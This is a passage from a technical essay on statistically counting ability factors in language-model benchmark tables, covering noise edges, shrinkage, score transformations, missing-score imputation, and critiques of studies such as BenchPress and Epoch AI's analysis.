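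To keep all the models, the analyst can subtract from each score the average for models released in the same quarter, then analyse the residuals together. This removes a trend of any shape, except for progress within a quarter, but it uses up more degrees of freedom than fitting a straight line. With fifty models spread over ten quarters, the residuals are equivalent to about forty independent models, which raises the edge for pure noise from 3.59 to about 4.

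If competitors quickly catch up with each other, models of the same age will differ little in general ability, even if that ability has improved enormously over the years. Most of the remaining differences would then come from specialisation and measurement error, so weak correlations within a quarter would not show that progress over the years had many separate causes.

### Changes between successive releases

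The closest equivalent to stock returns is the change in score from one model to its successor. If a developer's new model improves more than usual in mathematics, the analyst can check whether it also improves more than usual in coding.

Unlike fitting a trend line, using changes also deals with temporary leads. A developer usually builds on its previous model, so a lead in coding can last for several releases and then gradually disappear. Economists call a series a random walk if each value equals the previous one plus an independent change. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, showed that when many unrelated series are random walks, a few principal components account for nearly all the variation. *Beware of Spurious Factors* puts the first component's share at about 61%. According to *Spurious factors in data with local to unit roots*, these components reflect correlation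 over time within each series, not anything the series have in common.

Unrelated random walks are unlikely to explain the general factor. They rise and fall independently, so their first component would have both positive and negative weights, whereas the first component of real benchmark tables has positive weights on every benchmark. Random walks more plausibly explain second components, which have mixed weights.

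Whether to remove a trend or use changes is partly a matter of judgement. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, give the example of interest rates, which have fallen strongly since 1980. Economists could use the rates unchanged, remove a trend or take differences, and each choice may lead to different components. The paper instead forecasts every series from its own earlier values and applies principal component analysis to the forecast errors. A benchmark analyst could similarly predict each model's scores from those of its predecessor. If a model's lead carries over completely to its successor, the forecast errors are nearly the same as the changes, and if the lead fades, the forecast allows for that.

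One disadvantage of using score changes between a model and its successor is that they remove lasting differences between developers. If one company's models are always better at everything, that advantage is part of the general factor but does not appear in the changes. Time can also remain a shared cause, because a successor released after two years will usually have improved more on every benchmark than one released after three months. The analyst should therefore adjust for the time between releases.

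Measurement error is a more serious problem. The change in score from one model to the next includes the errors of both models. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the change has one of about 4.2. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 5 points and correlate at 0.8 between two benchmarks, the expected correlation between the measured changes is only about 0.47. Successive changes are also dependent, because an error that inflates a model's score increases the change from its predecessor and reduces the change to its successor.

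## Bounded scores and right-or-wrong answers

The argument for a general factor also assumes that linear correlation suits benchmark scores. Unlike stock returns, which have no upper limit and are occasionally extreme, benchmark scores must lie between 0 and 100%, and the answer to a single question is either right or wrong. The Ledoit–Wolf and Marchenko–Pastur formulas work fairly well with extreme values if these occur independently, but the limits on scores can make one ability look like two.

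### What the formulas require

The Marchenko–Pastur law does not need Gaussian data, and Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions it does need in *Phase transition for the smallest eigenvalue of high-dimensional sample correlation matrices*. The eigenvalues follow the law in large tables if the entries are independent draws from one distribution with a finite variance. For the largest eigenvalue to settle at the noise edge, the entries should also have a finite fourth moment (the average of their fourth powers). Both results hold for correlation matrices too. For covariance matrices, the fourth moment condition is strictly necessary. Without it, the most extreme entries in effect determine the largest eigenvalue, which follows a Fréchet distribution according to *Almost sure convergence of the largest and smallest eigenvalues* (2020). This distribution describes the maximum of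 heavy-tailed data.

Percentages meet both conditions, because a bounded score has finite moments of every order. But the conditions concern infinitely large tables. Suppose only one of fifty models scores above zero on a very hard benchmark. That model is 6.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the same model is the only one to score above zero on four such benchmarks, those benchmarks correlate perfectly and produce an eigenvalue of at least 4. This exceeds the edge of 3.59 for forty unrelated benchmarks, even though it depends on a single model.

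Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage depends more directly on fourth moments, because the estimate b² averages squared products of scores. *Optimal shrinkage covariance matrix estimation under random sampling from elliptical distributions* (2018) shows that the optimal intensity depends on kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. Data follow an elliptical distribution when, for example, each row is a Gaussian draw multiplied by its own random scale. If the forty benchmarks in the example followed such a distribution and each had an excess kurtosis of 3 (a Gaussian has 0), the optimal intensity would rise from 0.09 to about 0.19.

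The 2004 recipe can adapt to this because it estimates b² from the data, and Ledoit and Wolf call it "distribution-free". The rival formula, Oracle Approximating Shrinkage, was derived for Gaussian data and gives the wrong intensity when tails are heavy. *Extending the Oracle Approximating Shrinkage to General Distributions* (2026) incorrectly says that Ledoit and Wolf derived theirs for Gaussian data. The theory did have a small gap, because the 2004 proof assumed that the true means are known. In *Ledoit-Wolf linear shrinkage with unknown mean*, Oriol and Miot (2023) treat the case where the analyst has to estimate the means, as benchmark analysts always do.

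Nonlinear shrinkage assumes more. In the framework of Bun and colleagues, each variable must be a linear mixture of uncorrelated variables with bounded fourth moments, and a ceiling on scores breaks that linearity. Error bars also depend on the shape of the score distribution. *Error Propagation in Spectral Functionals of Shrinkage Covariance Estimators* (2026) corrects Gaussian intervals for kurtosis, but finds that the correction fails for skewed data and recommends a bootstrap instead. Scores are very skewed on benchmarks where most models score near 0% or most score near 100%.

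### Extreme days in the stock market

Stock returns have a tail exponent of about 3, so their variance is finite but their fourth moment is not. *Eigenvalue statistics of Elliptic Volatility Model with power-law tailed volatility* (2024) points out that the bulk of the eigenvalues would still follow the Marchenko–Pastur law if the returns were independent, but that the observed bulk does not.

A simulation in *Random Matrix Theory and Robust Covariance Matrix Estimation for Financial Data* (Frahm and Jaekel, 2018) shows why. It used 1,000 observations of 500 uncorrelated variables from a heavy-tailed Student distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a finite fourth moment. When every entry was independent, the eigenvalues fitted the Marchenko–Pastur law. When all the entries in a row shared one random scale, 24 eigenvalues were above the law's upper edge of 2.91, and the largest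 was 10.33. The variables were uncorrelated and equally heavy-tailed in both cases, but in the second case extreme values occurred together. This also happens in markets. For example, 239 stocks in the S&P 500 moved by more than 10% on 19 October 1987.

De Moraes, Macêdo and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenvalue Distribution of Empirical Correlation Matrices for Multiscale Complex Systems*, give the algebra. The sample matrix is a sum of one matrix per day, and each of these has a single non-zero eigenvalue of about qε, where ε is the variance of returns on that day. If all the other days have a variance of 1, one unusual day produces a separate eigenvalue of about

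qε + ε/(ε − 1)

provided that ε is above 1 + 1/√q. The second term comes from the noise on the other days. For their data, with q = 0.34, a day with ten times the normal variance would produce an eigenvalue of about 4.5, while the noise edge is 2.5.

Their data cover 424 American stocks over 1,259 days from 2020 to 2025. The ordinary law fitted the bulk poorly, even with q as a free parameter. They therefore generalised it by letting each day's variance fluctuate around a level that fluctuates more slowly around a long-run average. This version fitted the bulk very well, including its long upper tail, and raised the estimated share of noise in the total variance from 29% to 43%. The generalised law has no upper edge, so it gives no natural cut-off.

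The good fit does not prove that the whole tail is noise. Matching the eigenvalues requires the daily variance to have a standard deviation of about 1.6 times its mean, but the fit to the returns themselves implies only about 0.5. De Moraes and colleagues argue that the two fits describe different aspects of the data and need not agree. Alternatively, real correlations between stocks may produce part of the tail.

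Despite its name, the theory does not depend on time, because shuffling the days leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. It requires only that some rows vary more than others, which can also happen in a score table. If one of the fifty models in the example has deviations from the general factor twice as large as those of the other models, then ε = 4 and that model produces a second eigenvalue of about 2.3, above the corrected edge of 1.79. An analyst can check for this by summing each model's squared residuals after removing the general factor.

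Frahm and Jaekel recommend David Tyler's estimator, which gives each row less weight the further it is from the centre. In their simulation, it made the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law again. However, it needs more rows than columns, so it would barely work with fifty models and forty benchmarks and would fail for many larger benchmark tables.

### Floors and ceilings

A rise in ability from one level to the next may add 38 points to a benchmark score in the middle of the range and 2 points near the top. Two benchmarks of different difficulty therefore have a curved relationship even if they measure the same ability. In this invented example, five models have abilities θ of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and their scores follow the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^−(θ + c)), where c is 2 for the easy benchmark, 0 for the medium one and −2 for the hard one:

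| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 11.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 50.0 | 11.9 | 1.8 |
| C | 88.1 | 50.0 | 11.9 |
| D | 98.2 | 88.1 | 50.0 |
| E | 99.8 | 98.2 | 88.1 |

There is one ability and no noise, so the second eigenvalue ought to be zero. Three ways of computing the correlations give:

| Scores used | Easy and medium | Medium and hard | Easy and hard | Second eigenvalue |
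| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw percentages | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Logits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ranks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With raw percentages, a second component contrasts the easy benchmark with the hard one and accounts for 9% of the variance. Psychologists call this a difficulty factor. The models' scores on it form an arch, with the weakest and strongest models scoring lowest and the middle model scoring highest. The component is uncorrelated with ability even though ability completely determines it. Plotting the second component against the first is a useful check for a difficulty factor, because a real second ability would not usually produce an arch.

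The floor on GSM8K and the ceiling on HellaSwag could have produced the second component in Ilić and Gignac's data in the same way. That component also accounts for about 9% of the variance. This doesn't show that it is an artefact, but the analysis would need repeating with transformed scores before treating it as a second ability.

Ceilings can also create apparent trends. Sha and Zhao measured the participation ratio for 134 agents on SWE-bench Verified. As the average success rate rose from 25% to 66%, the ratio fell by 28%, as if the agents' abilities were becoming more one-dimensional. The trend disappeared when they used only the 70 of 500 tasks whose variance had changed little.

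### Logits and ranks

The logit of a score a is log(a/(1 − a)). It stretches differences near 0 and 100%, and it works perfectly in the example because the scores follow a logistic curve. Real scores may not follow one. For instance, guessing on a test with four options per question sets a floor of about 25%.

Logits also magnify measurement error near 0 and 100%. On a benchmark with 100 questions, the standard error of a logit is 0.2 for a model with a true score of 50% and about 0.7 for one at 98%. A score of exactly 0 or 100% has an infinite logit, so analysts often add 0.5 to the counts of both right and wrong answers. With that adjustment, going from no correct answers to one changes the logit about as much as going from 50% to 75%.

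Converting scores to ranks removes any curvature that preserves the order of the models, and it limits the influence of extreme scores. But it also makes a tiny gap between adjacent models count as much as a large one. Models D and E differ by 1.6 points on the easy benchmark, and with 100 questions they would tie or swap places in roughly a quarter of tests. Epoch AI's rank correlations are therefore protected from curvature but still affected by the noise on saturated benchmarks.

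The noise edge can still be used with ranks. *Spectral statistics of large dimensional Spearman's rank correlation matrix and its application* (2013) credits Bai and Zhou with proving that rank correlations between independent variables also follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. *Ties, Tails and Spectra* (2025) works out conditions for data with ties, which are common when several models score zero. *Limiting spectral distribution of large dimensional Spearman's rank correlation matrices* (Wu and Wang, 2021) proves that a generalised version of the law applies to variables that are correlated in the population, as benchmarks can be. An analyst who ranks the scores therefore still has to correct the edge for the general factor.

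No single transformation is best for every table. If a second component appears whether the scores are raw, converted to logits or ranked, curvature is an unlikely explanation. If it appears only with raw scores, it is probably a difficulty factor.

### Single questions

Some researchers correlate individual questions instead of benchmark totals, scoring each answer as 1 or 0. This gives many more columns but makes the difficulty problem much worse. Logits and ranks can't help, because any transformation of two values gives two values again and leaves the correlation unchanged.

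Suppose that 90% of models answer an easy question correctly and 10% answer a hard one correctly, and that ability alone decides who succeeds. Every model that solves the hard question also solves the easy one, but the correlation between the two questions is only 0.11, the highest value possible with those success rates. Two equally hard questions would have a correlation of 1. The correlation matrix for a test with twenty questions of each type would have eigenvalues of 22.2 and 17.8, so a single ability would look like two components of nearly equal size.

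One remedy is the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a continuous Gaussian variable underlies each answer and estimates the correlation between those variables. Sha and Zhao found that using it roughly halves the participation ratio, for example from 7.9 to about 4 for SWE-bench Verified. But these correlations are very imprecise when there are few models.

Shuffling the answers does not solve the problem, because it also removes the effect of general ability and so leaves no difficulty factor to compare with. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, Sha and Zhao found eight components above the level of shuffled data for 153 models. When they split the models into random halves, only the first component clearly reappeared in both, and the second did so marginally.

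### A one-skill test with 24 models

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Izhar Ali compares real answers with data simulated from a single skill. The study covers 24 open models, most of them small, from ten families, and 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each model answered every question four times, with the options rotated so that the correct answer appeared once at each letter.

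In the basic simulation, the probability that model m answers question i correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)))

where θₘ is the model's skill, bᵢ is the question's difficulty and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ali fitted this to the data, along with variants that allow for guessing, and used a variant as a null model only if it reproduced the size of the first eigenvalue.

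The clearest result comes from counting a question as correct only if the model was right in all four rotations. This left 391 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. The noise edge for a table of this shape is 25.4, but data simulated from one skill had a median second eigenvalue of 28.2. An analyst using the noise edge would therefore usually find a second skill in data that have only one. The mismatch is larger than these figures show, because Ali did not correct the edge for the skill factor, and the correction would have lowered it. The observed second eigenvalue was 29.0, which is unremarkable for data with one skill.

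A curve based on each question's success rate explained 39% of the variation in this second component's weights. The weights also seemed to group by subject, which could have been mistaken for evidence of separate areas of knowledge, but the variation left after fitting the curve showed no more grouping by subject than chance would produce.

When Ali used only the original order of the options, however, the second eigenvalue was 49.9, too large for the one-skill models that allow for guessing to explain. The second component followed the letter of the correct answer. When the order changed, a question's new weight correlated at 0.60 to 0.64 with the earlier weights of questions whose correct answer had previously had the same letter as its new one, but at no more than 0.16 with its own earlier weight.

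Llama-3.2-1B was largely responsible for the high second eigenvalue. It chose "A" in 81% of its replies, which made it look skilled at the questions whose answer was "A". Removing this model lowered the second eigenvalue to 35.0, within the range for a single skill, while removing any other model left the eigenvalue at 47 or above. One unusual row had created most of a component, much as the extreme day did in the stock market data. Some structure remained in the later components after the model was removed.

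Requiring four correct answers removes the effect of a letter preference on pure guesses. With this correction, a combined test of the second to fourth eigenvalues still narrowly rejected the one-skill models, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041. Ali's recalibration gave p-values from 0.017 to 0.057. The excess in the eigenvalues disappeared after dropping the 217 questions that had an unreadable reply from at least one model.

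Near-duplicate models seem to explain most of what was left. Ali listed groups of sibling models before running the test. Keeping only one model from each group ended the rejection in all 24 possible selections, while removing the same number of other models at random never did. Later analysis pointed to two pairs, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. But removing Llama-3.2-1B alone also ended the rejection, so the pairs may not be the whole explanation.

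These results don't show that the models have only one skill. In simulations, the test detected a second skill on the science and mathematics questions more than 90% of the time when it was as strong as the first, but only about 20% of the time when it was half as strong. MMLU is also narrow, with no agent tasks or long programming problems.

The letter effect should matter much less for benchmark totals than for single questions. In Ali's data, each letter was the correct answer to between 118 and 129 of the 500 questions, so gains on one letter mostly cancelled losses on the others. The effects of difficulty do not cancel this way, because a hard benchmark consists mostly of hard questions.

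## Missing scores and more benchmarks than models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, which their program BenchPress uses to predict missing scores. Only 23.3% of the table's cells contain a score. Having more benchmarks than models causes problems, but the missing scores cause more.

### More benchmarks than models

If the table were complete, the dimension ratio q would be 1.58 and the noise edge for unrelated benchmarks would be about 5.1. After subtracting the column means, 84 rows can differ in at most 83 independent directions, so at least 50 of the 133 eigenvalues would be exactly zero. The eigenvalues would still sum to 133, so the other 83 would average 1.6.

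A zero eigenvalue means that some weighted sum of the benchmarks has the same value for every model in the table. An analyst could therefore reproduce one benchmark's scores for all 84 models exactly from 83 other benchmarks, even if all the scores were random numbers, but the formula would be useless for predicting the score of an 85th model. The matrix also has no inverse, because inverting it means dividing by its eigenvalues. The inverse becomes inaccurate well before p reaches n. For a wide class of data, Bun and colleagues show that the eigenvalues of the inverse add up to 1/(1 − q) times their true total. At q = 0.8 the sum is five times the true total, and the error grows without limit as q approaches 1.

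The noise edge, clipping and parallel analysis don't require inverting the correlation matrix, and they work for any q. Clipping replaces all the bulk eigenvalues, including the zeros, with their average.

Linear shrinkage towards the identity also makes the correlation matrix invertible, because an intensity of s raises every zero eigenvalue to s. The review *Covariance Estimation* (2012) explains that Ledoit and Wolf designed their estimator to be invertible when there are few observations and many variables. But an invertible matrix can still be inaccurate. If every pair of the 133 benchmarks had a true correlation of 0.5, the optimal intensity would be about 0.06, so the fifty zero eigenvalues would become 0.06 when they should be 0.5.

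Nonlinear shrinkage needs a change when q is above 1, because the formula given earlier for ξ(λ) becomes zero divided by zero at λ = 0. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) describes how the 2020 version treats the zero eigenvalues as a separate case. They all receive the same value because nothing in the sample distinguishes their directions. Ledoit and Wolf's 2013 theory excludes q = 1 "for technical reasons".

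### Correlations computed pair by pair

When scores are missing, the simplest approach is to correlate each pair of benchmarks across the models that have both scores. If the blanks were random, two benchmarks would share about 4.6 models on average (84 × 0.233²), and roughly half of all pairs would share fewer than five.

Correlations computed from so few models can be strong by chance. For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the other benchmark most strongly correlated with it, using only pairs with at least five models in common. The median of these best correlations is 0.97, which they interpret as widespread redundancy. But a benchmark compared with 100 unrelated benchmarks, sharing five models with each, would also typically have a best correlation of about 0.97. Many real pairs share more than five models, so chance doesn't fully explain the result, but the 0.97 is weak evidence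 of redundancy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do warn about the 0.99 correlation between GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of search agents, which is based on five frontier models.

Pairwise correlations can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose benchmark B correlates at 0.8 with both A and C. In a complete table, A and C must then correlate at 0.28 or more. If each correlation comes from a different set of models, this limit need not hold, and A and C might correlate at −0.2. The matrix would then have eigenvalues of 2.04, 1.20 and −0.24. The negative eigenvalue implies a composite score with negative variance, which is impossible, so no complete table could produce this matrix. Since the eigenvalues must still add up to 3, the negative one also makes the others too large.

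Jurczak and Rohde (2015), in *Spectral Analysis of High-Dimensional Sample Covariance Matrices with Missing Observations*, worked out how far noise spreads the eigenvalues in this case. If every cell has the same chance f of containing a score, and the benchmarks are unrelated with variance 1, the eigenvalues follow a Marchenko–Pastur law that is wider by a factor of 1/f and shifted to the left by (1 − f)/f. The edges become

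((1 ± √q)² − (1 − f)) / f

For forty benchmarks and fifty models, this gives:

| Cells filled | Models shared by a pair | Lower edge | Noise edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50 | 0.01 | 3.59 |
| 90% | 40.5 | −0.10 | 3.88 |
| 50% | 12.5 | −0.98 | 6.18 |
| 23.3% | 2.7 | −3.24 | 12.1 |

In a table of this shape, losing little more than 1% of the cells is enough to produce negative eigenvalues. With 200 models instead of fifty, it takes a loss of about 30%.

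For a table with the dimensions and blanks of BenchPress, the formula gives noise eigenvalues between about −3.3 and 18.6. This range is only a rough guide, because the theory assumes large tables in which each pair shares many models, and the proof for the largest eigenvalue requires q to be below 1. A strong general factor would still stand out, since the first eigenvalue would exceed 18.6 if the pairwise correlations averaged more than about 0.13.

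Missing scores affect second factors much more. In a complete table, removing a general factor that explains half the variance halves the noise edge. When scores are missing, removing it lowers the edge less, because each missing score hides part of the model's general level and so turns some of the general factor into noise. For forty benchmarks and fifty models, the corrected edge is 1.79 with a complete table, but a rough calculation puts it at 4.4 or higher with half the cells filled. A second eigenvalue of 2.5 would therefore count as signal in the complete table but not in the half-filled one.

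Missing scores complicate shrinkage too. The usual estimate of the shrinkage intensity needs every model to have a score on every benchmark, because it multiplies each model's scores on every pair of benchmarks. Jurczak and Rohde show that when scores are missing, the distribution of the sample eigenvalues depends on the true eigenvectors as well as the true eigenvalues. The standard nonlinear shrinkage formulas use only the eigenvalues, so they cannot be applied directly.

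### How filling in scores creates factors

The alternative is imputation, which produces a complete table and therefore a valid correlation matrix, but the correlations depend on how the analyst fills the blanks. Using each benchmark's mean makes the benchmarks look less related than they are. With a random 23.3% of cells observed, a true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.12. More sophisticated methods make the benchmarks look more related than they are, because they predict missing scores from patterns in the observed ones and so reinforce those patterns.

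For example, suppose there are fifty models and forty unrelated benchmarks. Ten models have complete scores, and the other forty have so few that nearly all of their cells are filled with averages of the ten complete rows. An average of existing rows adds no new direction, so only about nine eigenvalues will be clearly above zero. They must add up to about 40, so they average about 4.4, above the edge of 3.59 for a complete random table. An analyst who used that edge would mistake several noise eigenvalues for real factors.

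Before its principal component analysis, Epoch AI converted the scores to logits and filled in missing ones by nearest-neighbour imputation, using a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. Each model needed at least eight scores. If all 39 benchmarks in the capability index had met the criteria for inclusion, a model with only eight scores would have had 31 imputed.

Whether this matters for the borderline second component depends on the comparison data, which Epoch AI describes as "randomly generated data of the same shape" without mentioning that any cells were deleted and imputed. If the random tables were complete, their eigenvalues were too small and the threshold was too low. Shadowing makes the threshold too high, and the published figures do not show which effect is larger. Imputation could also have strengthened the contrast between developers, since the models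 most similar to one Claude model are probably other Claude models.

A fairer comparison would give the random tables a general factor as strong as the observed one, delete the cells that are missing from the real table, and run the same imputation. This would account for both shadowing and imputation.

BenchPress uses a low-rank method, which assumes that a few factors generate all the scores. A table completed with two factors will look two-dimensional because 77% of its cells come from a two-factor formula. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* that standard methods of this type assume both low rank and randomly missing cells. Their model, MatrixFormer, does not fix the number of factors. When MatrixFormer and a standard regression method were both given 15 benchmarks, MatrixFormer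 predicted hidden scores in an earlier BenchPress table more accurately, so accurate prediction does not require a fixed rank of two.

Imputing first can also make predictions worse. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested a rival method, observational scaling laws, that needs a complete block of scores. Its median error was 5.9 points when they used only the eight best-covered benchmarks as inputs and filled in the gaps in those. When they filled in the whole table, the error rose to 12.2 points, worse than the 10.0 points from predicting each benchmark's mean.

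### Why the blanks are not random

In public benchmark data, a score's chance of being missing depends on its value and on the model's age, but all the formulas above assume that it doesn't depend on either.

Developers choose which results to publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give inconsistent figures for the share of scores that come from the model's own developer, about half in one place and roughly four in five in another. By either figure, selective reporting could have a large effect, and its direction depends on which results developers leave out.

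Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5 because both depend on a general factor, and developers publish a score only if it is better than the model's general level would predict. This removes the half of each benchmark's scores that fall below the prediction. The remaining scores vary less around it, so the correlation among published scores rises to 0.73. For forty such benchmarks, the first true eigenvalue would increase from 20.5 to about 30. If developers instead publish only scores above each benchmark's average, the published scores cover a narrower range of general ability, and the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.27.

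Developers also rarely run old models on new tests, and they stop reporting old tests once most models score near the maximum. As Epoch AI notes, benchmarks released far apart in time therefore have few models in common. Epoch's scores for METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Its scores for Fiction.liveBench, a test of long texts, cover only models released since December 2024. A pairwise matrix therefore mixes correlations that span six years of progress with others that span a single year.

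Some pairs of benchmarks may have no models in common. The data then contain no direct information about their correlation, and any correlation calculated after filling in the missing scores comes from the imputation method and the other benchmarks that link the two.

Newer theory does not yet cover this case. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (Huang and Gu, 2026) derives confidence intervals for factor models with missing cells and applies them to language models, but it assumes that every cell is equally likely to be observed. Huang and Gu warn that even then, the best-fitting solution can be spurious when many cells are missing.

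### Does BenchPress show two factors?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that the table is "effectively rank-2", meaning two numbers per model largely determine its scores on all benchmarks. They base this on predicting hidden scores and on smaller tables without blanks.

For the first part, they hid some of the scores, filled in the table using different numbers of factors, and compared the predictions with the hidden scores. The error was lowest with two factors, for both raw scores and logits. Near-copies of a model could make this test too easy, so they repeated it with the newest 17 models removed from the training data, predicting the rest of each one's scores from the older models and two-thirds of its own scores. Two factors were still best for logits, but for raw scores, one, two and three factors gave results too close to separate.

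The best number of factors for prediction may be smaller than the number that exist, because the data may not be good enough to estimate them all. The average benchmark in this table has about 20 scores, and some have only eight. Each extra factor adds a weight to estimate for every benchmark and a level to estimate for every model, so including a real but weak factor can make predictions worse.

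The detection formula shows roughly how strong a correlation must be to be detected. If the blanks are random, a group of m benchmarks with a residual correlation of r stands out only if (m − 1)r exceeds √q/f. This limit is 5.4 for the actual table, compared with 1.26 for a complete table of the same shape. The table's 21 coding benchmarks would therefore need a residual correlation above 0.27, compared with 0.06 in the complete table, and a group of ten would need 0.60 rather than 0.14. The minimum at two factors is thus good evidence that a third would not help prediction in this table, but weak evidence that no third factor exists.

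The best number of factors also depends on the method. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested two other factor methods, allowing each to use one, two, three or five factors. Non-negative matrix factorisation most often selected one factor, however the scores were transformed, and probabilistic matrix factorisation most often selected three or five. Both predicted less accurately than the method used to establish rank two, so these results deserve less weight.

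The second part of the evidence avoids imputation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took the largest sets of models with complete scores on 4, 7, 10 and 13 benchmarks, and found that two components explain more than 90% of the variance in each. The last two columns below are rough estimates of what two components would explain if the benchmarks were unrelated, and if only the first component were real and the rest were noise:

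| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two | First two, pure noise | First two, one real factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 64% | 95% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 60% | 87% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 64% | 92% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 65% | 94% |

In all four tables, the first component is much too large to be noise. The 90% figure for two components is weak evidence for the second, because a single factor plus noise would produce nearly the same totals. The observed totals are 2 to 4 percentage points higher. In the three tables with 6 to 11 models, this difference is borderline at best. In the table with 42 models, it is too large to be sampling noise if the benchmarks have equal leftover variance, but that table has only four benchmarks.

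The equal-variance assumption is doubtful. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe centring the columns of these tables but not standardising them, so benchmarks with widely spread scores count for more. If four unrelated benchmarks had standard deviations of 20, 5, 5 and 5 points, the first component would explain about 84% of the variance because it would match the first benchmark. The complete tables also consist of popular models and benchmarks, and these benchmarks may be more alike than the other 120 or so.

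The third result is that BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points when half of each model's scores were hidden. Predicting from a model's overall strength alone gave an error of 8.2 points on raw scores. BenchPress's accuracy is useful to someone deciding whether to run an expensive test, but it does not establish that two numbers are enough to describe a model, because BenchPress can use up to three: an overall offset and two factors. The hidden scores were all ones that somebody had chosen to publish, so the error could be larger for scores that nobody has reported.

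The second factor's meaning is also uncertain. Zeng and Papailiopoulos read it as a contrast between domains, with long-context and coding tests at one end and agentic search and competition mathematics at the other. But the mathematics end includes two recent contests, AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, while the coding end has older tests such as MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. Probably few models have scores on both groups, so the contrast may depend heavily on imputed scores and may partly separate old benchmarks from new ones.

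The first factor has better support. In the completed table, all 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on it. In the observed scores alone, 131 still correlate positively with the models' levels on this factor. This check is not fully independent, because the same scores helped determine those levels, but it shows that the imputed cells alone did not produce the positive weights.

### Later updates and denser tables

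The August 2026 version is larger but sparser, with 129 models, 253 benchmarks and 4,905 scores after the same filtering, which fill 15.0% of the cells. The dimension ratio rises to 1.96, and if scores were missing at random, two benchmarks would have an average of only 2.9 scored models in common. BenchPress's median error fell slightly to 4.4 points, the lowest of the methods tested. It also beat simple baselines on two independently compiled collections, HELM and Every Eval Ever. Its error was about 2.9 points on both, while predicting each benchmark's median gave errors of 4.1 and 7.0 points, respectively.

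The method predicts well in each of these updates, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not retest the number of factors. They kept it at two and did not report a new comparison of ranks or new complete sub-tables.

A smaller table might be better for counting factors. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos required at least 15 scores per model and 16 per benchmark, 53 models and 53 benchmarks remained, with 47.6% of the cells filled. Two benchmarks would share about 12 models on average instead of 4.6. The limit for detecting a group of benchmarks, √q/f, would fall from 5.4 to 2.1, so a group of ten would need a residual correlation of 0.23 to be detected, instead of 0.60. But stricter filtering favours well-known models and tests, so the results would describe a narrower population.

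## Tests that go beyond independence

The uncorrected noise edge and ordinary parallel analysis both compare a score table with one in which the benchmarks are unrelated. A table with a strong general factor will almost certainly fail this comparison, and the failure doesn't show whether there are further factors. The example with forty benchmarks and fifty models would fail just as clearly if it also had a coding factor, or if its benchmarks formed two unrelated groups. Sha and Zhao compared 22 benchmarks with random data and rejected independence for all of them, with p-values below 0.001, although the benchmarks differ greatly in structure.

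Other questions need other comparisons:

| Question | Comparison | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the benchmarks share anything? | Shuffled columns | Reading the result as a count of factors |
| Is there a second factor? | Data simulated from a fitted one-factor model | Leaving related models or score limits out of the simulation |
| Would the component recur with other models? | Random halves of the models | Halves too small to show a real component |
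| Is the component useful? | Predictions of held-out scores | Relatives of the held-out models in the training data |

Whether a component looks like noise can depend on the comparison. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, the first eigenvalue was 3.73 and the second was 1.49. Krakauer kept one factor because the second eigenvalue was below 1.92, the 95% limit from shuffled data. But the second component accounts for 66% of the variance left after the first. If there were only one real factor and the benchmarks had equal leftover variance, that share would typically be just under half. By a rough calculation, it would reach 66% in about one table in twenty, which makes the second component borderline by this test.

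Analysts can extend the one-factor simulation to more factors. *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020) describes the Comparison Data method, which simulates data with one factor, then two, and so on, until adding another factor no longer makes the simulated data more like the real data.

### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao's main measure is effective dimensionality (ED), which is the participation ratio applied mostly to single tasks. They subtract each task's average score, compute the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and take

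ED = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

For pure noise with variance 1, the eigenvalues average 1 and their squares average 1 + q, so the baseline is

p² / (p(1 + q)) = pn/(p + n)

The formula gives about 22 for forty benchmarks and fifty models. Sha and Zhao found that it agrees with shuffled data to within 10% for all 22 benchmarks.

BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, has the highest or second-highest ED in their collection, depending on the version. For the version with 153 models, ED is 28.9, against a noise baseline of 134.9. Eight components exceed the level of shuffled data, but only one or two recur across random halves of the models. These three counts differ because they measure different things.

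The 28.9 describes how evenly the variance is spread, and most of that variance could be noise. The first component has 16.5% of it. If the other 83.5% were pure noise, ED would be

1 / (0.165² + 0.835²/134.9) ≈ 31

One factor plus noise would therefore give almost the observed value. Sha and Zhao warn against reading ED as a literal count and describe it as an upper bound. But ED can also be too low, because a dominant first component pulls it towards 1 no matter how many weaker factors exist. For BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly, ED is 1.5 but parallel analysis keeps three components.

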